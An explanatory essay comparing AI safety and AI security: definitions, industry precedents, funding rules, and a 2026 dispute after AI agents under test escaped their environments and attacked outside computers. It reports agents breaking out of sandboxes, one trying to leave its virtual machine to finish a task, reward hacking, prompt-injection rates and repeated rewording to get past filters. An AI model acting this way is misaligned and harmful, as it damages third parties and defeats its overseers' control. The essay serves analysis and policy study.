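# AI safety and AI security: how the split shapes organizations and standards

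## How engineering, and then AI research, came to separate safety from security

In engineering, safety means protecting people and a system's surroundings from harm the system causes, traditionally unintended harm. Security means protecting a system, and what it holds, from people who deliberately act against it. AI researchers adopted both terms. They usually use "AI safety" for work to keep AI systems from causing harm and "AI security" for work to protect models, data and infrastructure from attack. Both meanings have changed over time, and companies, governments and standards bodies have drawn the boundary between them in different places. Safety and security specialists also belong to two professional communities that developed somewhat separately. In the summer of 2026, after AI agents under test at several companies broke into computers belonging to others, members of the two communities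 publicly disagreed about what had gone wrong.

### A lift that falls and a lift that someone sabotages

If the brake in a lift wears thin and the inspector misses it, the car can fall. Engineers call the worn brake a hazard, meaning a condition that can lead to harm. A hazard can hurt people without anyone intending harm. Safety engineers estimate how often the brake will fail and how badly people would be hurt, then add the precautions that the risk justifies, such as more frequent inspections or a governor that clamps the car to its rails when it moves too fast.

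*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives the dominant definition of safety in industry, under which a safe system may carry some risk of harm but no unacceptable risk. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and harm means damage to human health, property or the environment. The acceptable level of risk varies by industry, and setting it requires a value judgement.

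Now suppose that someone enters the machine room through an unlocked door and loosens the brake, or that a former contractor logs in to the lift's controller with a password nobody changed. The harm to passengers is the same as if the brake had worn out, but statistics on brake wear no longer help much, because the lift now has an adversary, someone who deliberately tries to make a system fail or to exploit it. The unlocked door and the old password are vulnerabilities, weaknesses that an adversary could exploit, whether or not anyone has. Any building has hundreds of them, so a security engineer decides which ones matter by writing down a threat model, an assumption about who could cause harm, with what access and what means. Keeping out a bored teenager in the lobby requires different locks from keeping out a technician with keys. If the threat model covers only the teenager, the lift is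 not badly designed just because the technician could defeat it.

Security engineers also sort what they protect into three properties. Confidentiality means that secrets, such as the access code for a lift's top floor, stay secret. Integrity means that nobody alters things, such as the lift's control software, without permission. Availability means that the system stays usable, so the lift comes when someone presses the button. None of these properties is defined in terms of injury. A thief who copies the access code has breached confidentiality even if he never uses it, and a security engineer will want to know about it that day, though a safety engineer may reasonably be unconcerned.

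The presence of an adversary changes the arithmetic as well as the locks. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, point out that accidental failures follow fairly stable patterns, so that past records yield decent probability estimates, rare shocks aside. Attackers study the defences and change their methods. A failure that chance would trigger one time in a million can happen every time for an attacker who controls the trigger. Safety work therefore tends to reduce the average loss, and security work the worst loss that an opponent can inflict. For a machine-learning model with adjustable settings θ, inputs x that arrive with their usual frequencies, and a loss L that measures how wrong the output is, the two aims look like this:

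Safety: choose θ to minimise the average over x of L(θ, x)

Security: choose θ to minimise the average over x of the maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ)

The extra symbol δ stands for the change an attacker makes to the input, and the threat model defines which changes are possible. If the threat model leaves out changes that a real attacker could make, the maximum comes out too low and the system looks stronger than it is.

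People who work on safety and people who work on security also read the same test result differently. Security researchers largely stop trusting a defence once a single attack gets through. Yet Qi and colleagues cite research in which defences that attackers had already beaten still made image classifiers more reliable under ordinary noise and blur. An organization that thinks only about attackers may discard a cheap measure that would have prevented many accidents. The opposite mistake is to test a measure against accidents and then rely on it against attackers.

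### What three older industries did

Airlines and their regulators run separate systems for safety and security. Safety covers standards for aircraft, maintenance and operating procedures. Security covers passenger and cargo screening, reinforced cockpit doors and armed officers on board. Qi and colleagues note that the two draw on different expertise, budgets and organizations. Aviation is an easy case for separation because the mechanic who inspects an engine and the officer who runs a scanner seldom need each other's knowledge.

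In nuclear power, diplomats also negotiated safety (preventing accidents) separately from security (preventing theft and sabotage), and the two acquired different treaties, laws and habits of sharing information. Secrecy explains part of this. A government gives away little by teaching another country how to keep a reactor from overheating, but explaining how it guards its own reactors may reveal how to get past the guards. Qi and colleagues draw here on work by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist and one of their co-authors, who found that the United States could often transfer safety technology where it could not transfer security technology.

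That policy works only if both governments know which of the two they are discussing, and translation made this difficult. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and Russian uses *bezopasnost* for both, so negotiators had to spell out a distinction that English makes with separate words. Qi and colleagues expect similar trouble with AI. American officials might propose an agreement on "AI safety" and mean it to cover defence against attackers without saying so, while their counterparts, used to the nuclear division, assume it doesn't. The nuclear sector has meanwhile begun to reconsider how far it separates the two. In 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that its safety and security communities would gain from working together more closely.

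Medical devices are the most instructive of the three, because the separation left manufacturers with a working safety process that didn't lead them to think about attackers. The US Food and Drug Administration's quality rules already required manufacturers to manage risk. An engineer following such a process for an insulin pump would ask what happens if the motor stalls or the battery dies. She could complete it conscientiously without ever asking what happens if a stranger sends the pump a command over the radio link. In 2014 the agency issued guidance to make sure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity, and in 2022 Congress passed a law that required them to.

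The older industries' division between safety and security entered AI policy partly through official guidance, although AI may be too unlike aircraft and pumps for the division to carry over. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its 2023 framework for managing AI risk, lists safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. It advises people working on AI safety to take cues from transport and healthcare, and refers those working on security to its own cybersecurity framework.

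### Two research traditions in AI

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) traces the field of AI safety to worries about the long-term alignment and control of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI able to do most of what people can do. Alignment means getting a system to pursue what its makers actually want. In the 2000s, a few small groups were preoccupied with these problems, among them the Singularity Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They worried about danger from the system itself and from the mistakes of well-meaning builders, and little about outside attackers.

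In 2016 "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Dario Amodei and colleagues, brought the subject closer to everyday machine learning. The paper focused on accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by badly designed systems, and acknowledged security as a neighbouring field. One typical problem is reward hacking, in which a system meets its stated objective in a way nobody wanted. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own camera. Another is the side effect, in which a system reaches its goal but does damage on the way. In both cases the fault lies in the objective that people wrote, and no one has tampered with the system.

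Meanwhile, researchers with a background in computer security were studying what an attacker could do to a machine-learning model. Early in the 2010s they showed that an attacker could alter an input so that a trained model misread it. These altered inputs, which they called adversarial examples, could look unchanged to a person when the input was an image. Others studied data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. Adding a small number of altered items can produce a model that works normally until its input contains a signal the attacker chose, and then misbehaves. A third group extracted information about the training data from the models themselves. Reza Shokri and colleagues worked out how to tell, from a model's predictions alone, whether a particular person's record had been in its training data, and by 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues could recover passages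 of training text word for word from a language model.

These attacks fit easily into the three properties that security engineers protect. Extracting training data breaches confidentiality, adversarial examples and poisoning breach integrity, and flooding a service with requests until it stops answering attacks availability. Researchers also adopted habits from the security field. From about 2016, anyone who proposed a defence against adversarial examples could expect other researchers to publish an attack that broke it, often soon afterwards.

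The separation was never complete. People on both sides knew about each other but disagreed about which field included the other. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues classed many security problems as part of machine-learning safety, and the organizers of a workshop that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, noted that there were two communities and asked them to collaborate. By 2023, some security writers were instead treating AI safety as a branch of AI security. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, preferred three categories: alignment, systems safety and security.

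The clearest evidence of the split, though, is in funders' rules. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation set up a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which asked for work on robustness, reliability under uncertainty and safe behaviour in unfamiliar settings. It ruled out "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was already paying for that research through a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, or GARD. The word "robustness" appears in both. A researcher who wanted a vision system to cope with fog on a road sign could apply to the science foundation, but one who wanted it to cope with a sticker designed to fool it had to look elsewhere, even if much of the engineering was the same.

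Qi and colleagues also see the split in the 2023 technical report that introduced Meta's language model Llama 2. They found 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", none of the five about the security of AI. A word count is crude evidence, since a report can discuss attackers at length without using the word "security". But they also argue that this report, like those from OpenAI and Google in the same period, seldom examined systematically what a determined attacker could do to the model. Their criticism describes the companies' practices at that time, not their current ones.

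### How "AI safety" came to include misuse

While the two research traditions stayed separate, the phrase "AI safety" came to cover more subjects. Fearnley and Habli describe this as "concept creep", a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the way words for harm expand in meaning over the years. The words expand horizontally when people apply them to new kinds of thing, and vertically when people apply them to milder versions of the old kind. "Bullying" once referred to children who repeatedly and deliberately picked on someone weaker. People later applied it to adults at work and messages online (horizontal), and to acts that were neither repeated nor intended (vertical).

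Fearnley and Habli start from the safety engineer's definition of safety and find that it has expanded both horizontally, to new kinds of harm, and vertically, to less severe harm. They say the two large horizontal additions are systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software or damage to democratic institutions, and existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could end or permanently cripple human civilization. Vertically, the threshold for harm to health has dropped from injury and trauma towards ordinary emotional wellbeing. They see some sign of this in the EU's AI Act, which bans certain manipulative techniques if they are likely to cause physical or psychological harm.

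Whether existential risk is a new concern depends on where the history starts. It is new compared with the safety of lifts and reactors, but in the history that Lin, Sun and Shroff give, AI safety began with existential risk and came to include bias, reliability and everyday products later. Fearnley and Habli partly allow for this, noting that they are tracking a change of context from safety in general to AI safety as well as a change over time. Still, it may be more accurate to say that two or three groups with different worries came to share one name than that one field outgrew its bounds, as "creep" suggests.

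Misuse, in which a person uses a working AI system for a harmful purpose, is the addition to AI safety that matters for its boundary with security. It is not one of Fearnley and Habli's main examples, but it appears throughout the documents they cite. The British government's discussion paper for its 2023 AI Safety Summit sorted the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. In the same year the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, divided AI safety harms into accidents, misuse by bad actors, structural harms to society and "upstream" harms such as poor labour conditions in the supply chain. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio and about a hundred other experts published in January 2025, listed malicious use alongside malfunctions and systemic risks.

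Once misuse counts as a safety problem, safety can no longer be defined as dealing with harm that nobody intended. Someone who asks a chatbot to help him make a poison intends harm, which makes him an adversary, but he may have used the chatbot's ordinary interface without breaking into anything. Safety teams took on misuse with tools they had developed mostly for accidents. They collected examples of bad requests and trained models to refuse them, which amounts to minimising the average loss over a fixed set of examples. Adversaries responded by looking for requests that were not in the set.

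Some observers thought the word "safety" had come to cover too much. After the 2023 summit, John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the US workplace-safety agency taking charge of discrimination and layoffs too. Fearnley and Habli credit the expansion with making people look at a wider range of harms and state which ones they mean. They also say it has brought quarrels within the field and a risk of "safetywashing", in which developers present general improvements in a model as progress on safety. They decline to say whether the expansion has been good or bad overall.

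A misunderstanding could also leave security out of the law. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who campaign for "AI safety" regulation and assume the term includes defence against attackers. The legislators, who know the distinction between safety and security from aviation or nuclear power, read "safety" narrowly and write a law that doesn't cover security. Although everyone has acted in good faith, the law has the same gap that arose with medical devices.

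### The quarrel of 2026

By the mid-2020s the two communities had different worries about the same companies. In 2023 a new generation of chatbots prompted an open letter calling for a pause in "giant AI experiments". Its concern was loss of control, meaning that an AI system might depart from the limits people had set for it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Securing the Frontier* reports that many cybersecurity professionals were more concerned with how well the AI laboratories protected themselves and their models, and with what AI would do for hackers and defenders. Their customers reinforced these priorities. In *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, the founder of an AI security business recalls that most organizations had little interest in long-term safety risks but cared a lot about data privacy, regulatory compliance and their own reputations.

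In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models whose hacking skills it was testing had broken out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had gone to the police before it learned whose models were responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that observers considered the incident the first real-world case of the loss of control researchers had long feared, and that many had called it a warning shot.

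Many security professionals were unimpressed by these breakouts. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that people who build AI agents for defenders said at the Black Hat security conference in August that they had seen them for years. Snehal Antani, chief executive of the security company Horizon3.ai, described a prototype that his co-founder ran on a home network in 2019. The agent found the administration page of a sound card, searched the web for its default password and logged in. A badly configured firewall then let the agent leave the home network and start scanning other systems. Antani said that the big laboratories' "fear-mongering" was producing a "collective eye roll" among practitioners. Evan Peña of Armadin, another security start-up, described an agent that was meant to find a hidden token in an exercise. It instead tried to break out of the virtual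 machine hosting the exercise because it reasoned that the token might be stored outside.

These stories show that an agent built to look for weak points will not stop at the limits of the exercise unless something stops it. They are a weaker reason for calm, because Antani and Peña sell security products and the 2019 agent got in with a default password, whereas OpenAI's agent used a zero-day, a flaw still unknown to the software's maker. If the behaviour really was familiar by 2019, the laboratories' lack of preparation is also harder to excuse, as several practitioners concluded. The experts in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) attribute the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic to preventable weaknesses in test environments that people had built.

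Part of the argument was over the word "rogue". In Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, a researcher at a security vendor agreed with the computer scientist Salvatore Stolfo that none of the models had gone rogue, since they only pursued the goals people had assigned them. The same article distinguishes two cases. Anthropic's model acted on the assumption that it was in an isolated exercise, but a configuration error had exposed real systems to it. OpenAI's model seems to have detected the boundary and treated it as an obstacle to finishing the task.

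A security engineer would conclude from both that systems need stronger barriers. But an AI safety researcher can accept every fact in Stolfo's account and reach the opposite verdict on OpenAI's case. Since the robot with the camera, that field has warned that a system could, without any malice, pursue its assigned goal past a limit it has registered. Saying that the models merely followed their goals therefore doesn't settle much, because the two sides disagree about whether that is reassuring.

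Martin Alderson, a software engineer, suggests in *AI safety vs security* that AI laboratories have wrongly applied the habits of safety work to security. Companies make a model refuse dangerous requests by training it and by adding classifiers, separate models that screen what users send. Both methods catch most but not all dangerous requests, and making them stricter blocks more harmless ones. Security engineers hold an individual fix to a stricter standard. SQL injection is an old attack in which someone smuggles database commands through a web form, and Alderson writes that nobody would call it fixed if the fix worked 99.99% of the time.

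Alderson's example is a post by Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who wrote that prompt injection (planted instructions that a model reads and then follows) was largely solved in practice. In the benchmark attached to the post, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against the best model 2% of the time. Alderson estimates that an attacker would need roughly 500 attempts to succeed, which would give about an even chance if the attempts are independent. He compares this with a timing attack on the AES encryption standard that took hundreds of millions of measurements and still led manufacturers to change their chips.

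Alderson concedes that no whole system is ever perfectly secure, and he applies his all-or-nothing standard to patches for known holes. But a language model's tendency to follow planted instructions isn't that kind of hole, and nobody has a patch for it that works every time. His own remedy is to restrict the model's surroundings by running hacking tests only on machines with no internet connection. That makes sense for a test, but it is less useful for a product meant to read email and browse the web.

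By September the opposing view had also reached the press. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reported researchers' warnings that better security controls alone would not prevent a repeat. The most useful witness may be Joshua Saxe, who led AI security at Meta and has ties to both camps. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, he agreed with the critics about the recent past, saying that known, basic measures would have stopped the incidents, such as tighter restrictions on what the models could reach and people watching what they did. He blamed a rushed culture in which training teams ran their systems like a graduate-student laboratory, which he found ironic at companies that talk about safety all the time.

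But Saxe limited that judgement to the capabilities of the day, "or maybe three months ago". Developers want models that can do real work over several days, so they train thousands of copies at once and give them more realistic access, including the ability to download software. Each step makes containment harder. He therefore wanted models trained not to hack strangers in order to pass a test, and wanted their reasoning and internal workings monitored. Safety researchers had already worked out much of this, but the companies had not adopted it. If he is right, the practitioners at Black Hat correctly diagnosed July's failure, but their solution will work only for a limited time.

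The term "AI security" was also broadening during this period. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society. Its priorities range from deterring foreign governments that might steal AI models to preparing for AI systems that attack the computers they run on. AI safety researchers would regard the second problem as part of their own field. One coauthor, Buck Shlegeris, comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Several others disclose that they work for companies that stand to sell the services they recommend. The paper also calls for shared terminology across the field.

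In October, *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026) described the AI safety and cybersecurity communities as still clashing over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe.

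## Three ways to draw the line, tested on hard cases

People who sort an AI failure into safety or security usually rely on one of three criteria. They ask whether anyone intended the harm, whether the system or the people around it needed protecting, or whether the defender should worry about the average loss or the worst one. By all three criteria, a worn lift brake is a safety problem and a stolen access code is a security problem, so engineers seldom had to say which one they were using. The criteria often give different answers for language models and AI agents.

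### By intent

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* distinguishes safety from security by intent. It defines AI safety as avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes" to individuals, environments or institutions, even when the system's inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. It defines AI security as staying "resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations", so that confidentiality, integrity and availability are preserved in the presence of adversaries.

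They explain the difference with an analogy from communications. Suppose Alice sends Bob an order to pay 100 pounds, and noise on the line turns it into 900. To catch such errors, she adds a checksum, a short number that anyone can calculate from the message by a public rule. If the rule were simply to add up the digits, Alice would send a checksum of 1, and Bob would get 9 from the garbled order and know that something went wrong. Real networks use a better rule, the cyclic redundancy check (CRC). Alice sends the message m along with S = CRC(m), and Bob checks whether the message he received, m′, satisfies CRC(m′) = S.

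The checksum fails if Eve, who wants Bob to pay 900, can intercept the message. She changes the amount, works out the new checksum and sends both, and Bob's check passes. Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), where only she and Bob know the key k. Eve knows the MAC function but can't compute the right S for the changed message without k.

A message authentication code also detects noise, because an altered message no longer matches its code, whatever the cause. So in this example the security tool also does the safety tool's job, but Alice and Bob must share a key and keep it secret. Language models have no equivalent tool, because honest and hostile requests arrive as the same kind of text and no key can be used to distinguish them.

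Lin, Sun and Shroff say a security problem requires an asset worth protecting, an adversary (who may be an insider) and a vulnerability the adversary can use. They apply the same test to misuse. It is a safety failure when a patient relies on a chatbot's wrong medical advice, and a security failure when an attacker uses prompt injection to get malicious code out of a chatbot.

But their two definitions don't cover every case. Suppose a man asks a chatbot in plain words for malicious code, and it complies. He intends harm, so the outcome is hardly unintended. Yet he only used the system and didn't attack its data, algorithms or operations. Their summary for chatbots lists harmful instructions under safety and deliberate misuse to generate malicious code under security, so his case fits both categories.

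One could avoid this problem by asking only what the developer intended. Then the man's malicious code is a safety failure, but so is every successful attack, since developers don't intend those either. There is also an objection from safety engineering. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that safety engineers must look for harm that follows from a system doing exactly what its makers wanted. Her example is an automated car that its makers require to get into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids the car to cross a lane boundary if that would force other road users to brake, accelerate or corner too sharply. A car could meet the first requirement and still cause a crash.

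The definition in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* works for this example because it concerns unintended outcomes and nobody wanted the crash. It is harder to apply to a company that knows its hiring model rejects qualified women and keeps selling it, because the company may not want the harm but does expect it.

### By what is protected

Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety protects the world from harm caused by the system, while security protects the system from outside threats. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) credits a similar formula to Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study how to justify trust in critical systems, but warns that it isn't a complete definition.

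Motive doesn't matter under this criterion. Khlaaf, who draws the same distinction, writes that security threats are "often" adversarial, which leaves room for threats that aren't. If lightning shuts down a data centre, the loss of availability is a security problem even though no one attacked anything. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the software company Red Hat, counts harm from a system's use as a safety matter whether that use was "intended or not", so the case of the man with the plain request clearly falls under safety. The criterion is also convenient for incident responders, because damage is easier to see than motive, which often takes weeks to establish.

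In many incidents, harm runs first in one direction and then in the other. For example, an attacker takes over a car's controls, and the car then hits someone. Qi and colleagues treat the takeover as a security failure and the injury as a safety failure, so for them the criterion classifies each step in the incident but not the incident as a whole. In a subtler example from Zhao, a carmaker argues that its automated vehicle has a safeguard for every hazardous situation on its list. An attacker bypasses the signature check on wireless updates and installs software that changes a threshold in the car's perception system. The attack is a security matter, but it defeats the safety argument. Reviewers who ask only whether the list of hazards is complete may never ask to see a threat model or any evidence about the signature check.

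Safety features can also give attackers a way in. Zhao mentions remote diagnostic interfaces and emergency maintenance passwords, which engineers add so that someone can deal with a fault quickly.

The main difficulty is deciding what belongs to the system. Critics of jailbreak research have pointed out that the bomb-making advice researchers extracted was naive and impractical, and so endangered nobody. Qi and colleagues answer that the guardrail is a property of the system worth protecting, and that an attacker who breaks it has caused a security failure however poor the advice. That is a reasonable way to prepare for models that give better advice, but it makes the category of security failures very large. If every guardrail is part of the system, any harm an adversary causes by getting past one is a security failure as well as a safety failure.

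Agents make the boundary even harder to draw. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adopts the definitions from *AI Safety vs. AI Security* but stresses that safety is a property of the whole system. A well-aligned model can still behave unsafely because of its tools, its memory or the documents it retrieves. For example, an email assistant might read a message with instructions planted in it. Engineers who define the system as the model will see an attack from outside, while those who define it as the whole product, including the mailbox, will see hostile text that was already inside when the model read it. They will therefore look for the fault in different places.

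### By how risk is measured

A third way to tell the fields apart is by the number each tries to keep small, the average loss for safety and the worst loss for security. For a system that answers requests, the two aims are:

Safety: choose θ to minimise E[L(θ, x)], with x drawn from D

Security: choose θ to minimise the maximum of L(θ, a) over all a in A

As before, θ stands for the settings a developer can adjust, x for an input (here a request) and L for the loss, which now grows with the harm done. D describes how often each kind of request arrives in ordinary use, and E is the expected value, the average weighted by those frequencies. The letter a is a request an attacker picks, and A is the set of requests available to the attacker under the threat model.

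The earlier security formula, for image classifiers, took the maximum for each input and then averaged over inputs, because the attacker could only alter inputs that were already being sent to the classifier. A chatbot user writes the whole request, so the formula for chatbots keeps the maximum and omits the average.

If A includes every ordinary request, keeping the maximum below some limit also keeps the average below it. In practice nobody gets the maximum that low, and trying to do so has drawbacks. Qi and colleagues point to adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to withstand them. This improves the worst case but tends to make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

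A filter shows how far apart the two measures can be. Suppose it misses one harmful request in 1,000. A novelist researching a murder asks one question that goes further than she meant. She gets dangerous material with probability 0.1%. Someone else wants that material and keeps rewording the request. If every version has its own 0.1% chance, the filter catches all of n versions with probability 0.999ⁿ, so the chance that at least one gets through is:

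1 − 0.999ⁿ

A script can easily try roughly 693 versions of a request, which gives an even chance that at least one gets past the filter. That chance rises to about 63% after 1,000 versions and about 99% after 5,000, even though the filter's miss rate stays at 0.1% per request.

The formula assumes that each version's chance is independent of what the filter did with earlier ones, but real rewordings resemble each other. At the other extreme, the filter might always miss one subject in 1,000 and always catch the rest, however they are phrased. A person who wants help with one particular subject would then have the same 0.1% chance after 5,000 attempts as after one. Attackers can also do better than the formula suggests, since they learn from refusals and drop the approaches that fail. Providers can reduce an attacker's chances by closing accounts. If an account lasts for only 50 attempts,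 its owner's chance falls to about 5%, although opening another account would raise it again.

Once someone publishes a version that works, other people can use it without searching, and each succeeds on the first attempt until the provider blocks that wording and close variants. If 1% of harmful requests are copies of the published one, the filter's overall miss rate also rises, from 0.1% to about 1.1%, because D now contains the attack. A miss rate that a safety team measured accurately before publication would now be too low.

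The same measure can therefore look good to one field and poor to the other. Qi and colleagues discuss watermarks, hidden patterns that mark text or images as the work of AI. Watermarks help readers in ordinary cases, when nobody tries to remove them, but they may never be reliable against a determined opponent, because for any watermarked text there is an unmarked one that means the same thing. Qi and colleagues worry that legislators will write rules suited to ordinary cases and expect them to work against such opponents too.

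This criterion doesn't cleanly separate the two fields, though. Safety engineers also consider worst cases. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) repeats their usual definition of a hazard, a state that leads to a loss when combined with "a particular set of worst-case environment conditions". An engineer can ask what happens when a brake weakens on an icy hill without assuming an attacker. Security teams, in turn, routinely use likelihoods. Khlaaf notes that common vulnerability scoring schemes aim to measure both severity and likelihood, though she cites criticism that the scores are subjective.

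Her deeper objection concerns D. Mechanical parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, but software fails systematically, meaning that the same flaw produces the same failure whenever the same conditions return, and only a design change removes it. Estimating the probability of failure therefore requires knowing how often those conditions will occur. Developers of general-purpose models rarely say what conditions their models are meant for, and Khlaaf argues that this makes their safety intractable to assess. She proposes borrowing the "operational design domain" from automated driving, a written description of where and how a system should work. The safety formula needs something like it to define the D it averages over.

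Sources disagree about which kind of risk is stable. Qi and colleagues describe accidental failures as fairly stable and attacks as always changing, while Sidhpurwala and colleagues call vulnerabilities static and safety hazards dynamic. Both have a point, because they are describing different things. A flaw in released code remains until someone repairs it, but attackers keep inventing ways to exploit it. Similarly, a chatbot may make rude remarks at a constant rate even as a society's view of what is offensive changes.

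For some rules, enforcement in code can remove the difference between the average and the worst case. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that do a limited job, such as handling airline bookings. In one benchmark, replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20%. This is a large improvement in the average, but it doesn't guarantee that any single run will follow the rules. In the same benchmark, an agent could cancel a flight that had already flown, because the rule against it appeared only in the agent's written instructions. If ordinary code checks the flight's status and refuses the cancellation, the flight stays booked even when the model is confused, whether by accident or by someone's design. Across three benchmarks, Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 74% of the rules,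 and that 95% of those needed only simple checks. The remaining rules depend on judgement, so the difference between the average and the worst case remains for them.

### Six cases

The table applies each criterion to six short cases.

| Case | By intent | By what is protected | By how risk is measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medical model is less accurate for one group of patients | Safety | Safety | Safety, though an overall average can hide it |
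| A thief copies a model's weights and hasn't used them yet | Security | Security | Security: ordinary use is unchanged but the worst case is worse |
| A curious user provokes abusive output | Unclear: he wanted the output but no harm | Safety if it hurts someone; also security if the guardrail is part of the system | Safety for a stray remark; security if he keeps trying |
| A jailbroken model gives dangerous advice | Security | Both | Security |
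| An employee alters a model's instructions | Security if he means harm; safety if he blunders | Security if he lacked permission; otherwise unclear | Either: how often edits go wrong, or the worst edit his access allows |
| An agent breaks into an outside computer to finish its task | Safety, unless an agent can have intentions | Safety for the developer; security for the computer's owner | Security: the agent searches for a way through |

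The three criteria agree about the medical model, but an average can hide the problem. Suppose the model errs on 20% of patients in a group that makes up 3% of the total, and on 5% of everyone else. The overall error rate is 5.45%, close to 5%. To find the problem, testers have to look for the group with the worst result, which means taking a maximum even though there is no adversary. The stolen weights are also an easy case, provided that L counts more than injuries to date. Otherwise, the theft scores zero until the thief uses the weights to injure someone.

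Sorting by intent works only if one person's intention settles the matter and somebody knows what that intention was. The curious user fails the first condition. Qi and colleagues call such users a grey area and cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that misbehaved in 2016 after people fed it hostile messages, some of them only for amusement. The employee case can fail the second condition, because a malicious edit and a careless one can be identical, and the company may not know which it has found when it discovers the edit.

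The agent is a stranger case because no person intended the break-in. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sorts risks by who the adversary is. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment, where the system takes actions it knows its developer didn't intend. Mistakes have no adversary, because the system doesn't realise it is causing harm. A fourth category, structural risks, covers harm from many interacting agents where no single one is at fault.

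These categories distinguish between the break-ins of summer 2026. Anthropic's model, which mistook real systems for part of an exercise, would count as mistaken, while OpenAI's, which seems to have noticed the boundary, comes closer to misalignment. Under DeepMind's scheme, developers would treat OpenAI's model as an opponent and Anthropic's as a machine that needs better testing. But investigators must first establish what a model had registered at the time, which may be no easier than establishing an employee's motive.

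Sorting cases by what is protected requires a single system with a single boundary. The jailbreak doesn't meet this condition because the guardrail is inside the system and the harm from the model's advice occurs outside it. Whether the jailbreak is labeled a safety failure or a security attack can have legal consequences. Qi and colleagues suggest that a company with no guardrails could be liable in the United States for harm resulting from its model. If the company followed best practice and users got past the guardrails, a court might find that the users' actions had broken the causal link between the company and the harm. The company would then have good reason to call the event an attack.

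The agent's case involves two systems with different owners. The break-in at Hugging Face was both a failure by OpenAI's system to avoid harming others and a breach of Hugging Face's computers. The employee poses a different problem because he may have had permission to make the edit. An insider like him doesn't come from "the world" in the sense the criterion needs.

Sorting by measurement works only if adversaries alone search for failures. But an agent trained to finish its task will also try one route after another until something works, without any ill will. If one course of action in 1,000 leads out of the test environment, at least one of 5,000 runs will almost certainly take it, by the same arithmetic as for the filter. The true probability could be much lower, because copies of one model resemble each other and their runs aren't independent. But developers train such copies by the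 thousand and reward whatever succeeds.

When choosing a test, it may therefore help more to ask whether anything is searching for the failure than to ask about anyone's intentions. Burglars, bored users and persistent agents all search, but line noise doesn't. A tester who expects a search should look for the worst case, even if no one involved is malicious. Deciding whom to punish still depends on motive, and deciding whom to warn depends on who could be hurt.

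### Which field contains the other

Since the criteria give different answers, writers also disagree about whether one field is part of the other. Those who put security inside safety usually argue that attacks matter because they hurt someone, so an attack is one more cause of harm for the safety engineer to consider. Khlaaf writes that a threat can count as a type of hazard, and that safety frameworks can therefore often include threat models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies this idea. STPA, or systems-theoretic process analysis, traces how a system's parts, its operators and its surroundings can combine to cause a loss even when no single part fails. The paper avoids the word "accident" to cover deliberate misuse, and treats "vulnerability" as another word for hazard. However, it still describes an incident as an "unplanned" event, which doesn't fit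 sabotage.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, defines safety and security separately but examines security through its effects on users' safety. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. Its glossary counts harm from malicious misuse under safety and limits security to resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of source code.

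This arrangement makes it easy to overlook breaches that have hurt nobody. A safety engineer who starts from injuries and traces their causes has little reason to investigate stolen model weights that have not been used. Khlaaf reduces the problem by listing data, computing power and parts of the AI system among the assets that a risk assessment should cover. Even so, an assessor who lists attacks as hazards may estimate how often they will happen as if attackers did not respond to defences.

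Others put safety inside security. Qi and colleagues cite the security writer Joseph Thacker, who in 2023 treated AI security as the larger field. Gekker and colleagues don't go that far, but their agenda for AI security covers a good deal of AI safety too. It includes AI systems that attack their own hosts, and mechanisms that provably prevent "dangerous or unaligned AI actions", such as an AI system sending data out without authorisation. Security methods suit an agent that searches for a way out, and calling the agent a threat brings in people who know how to contain threats.

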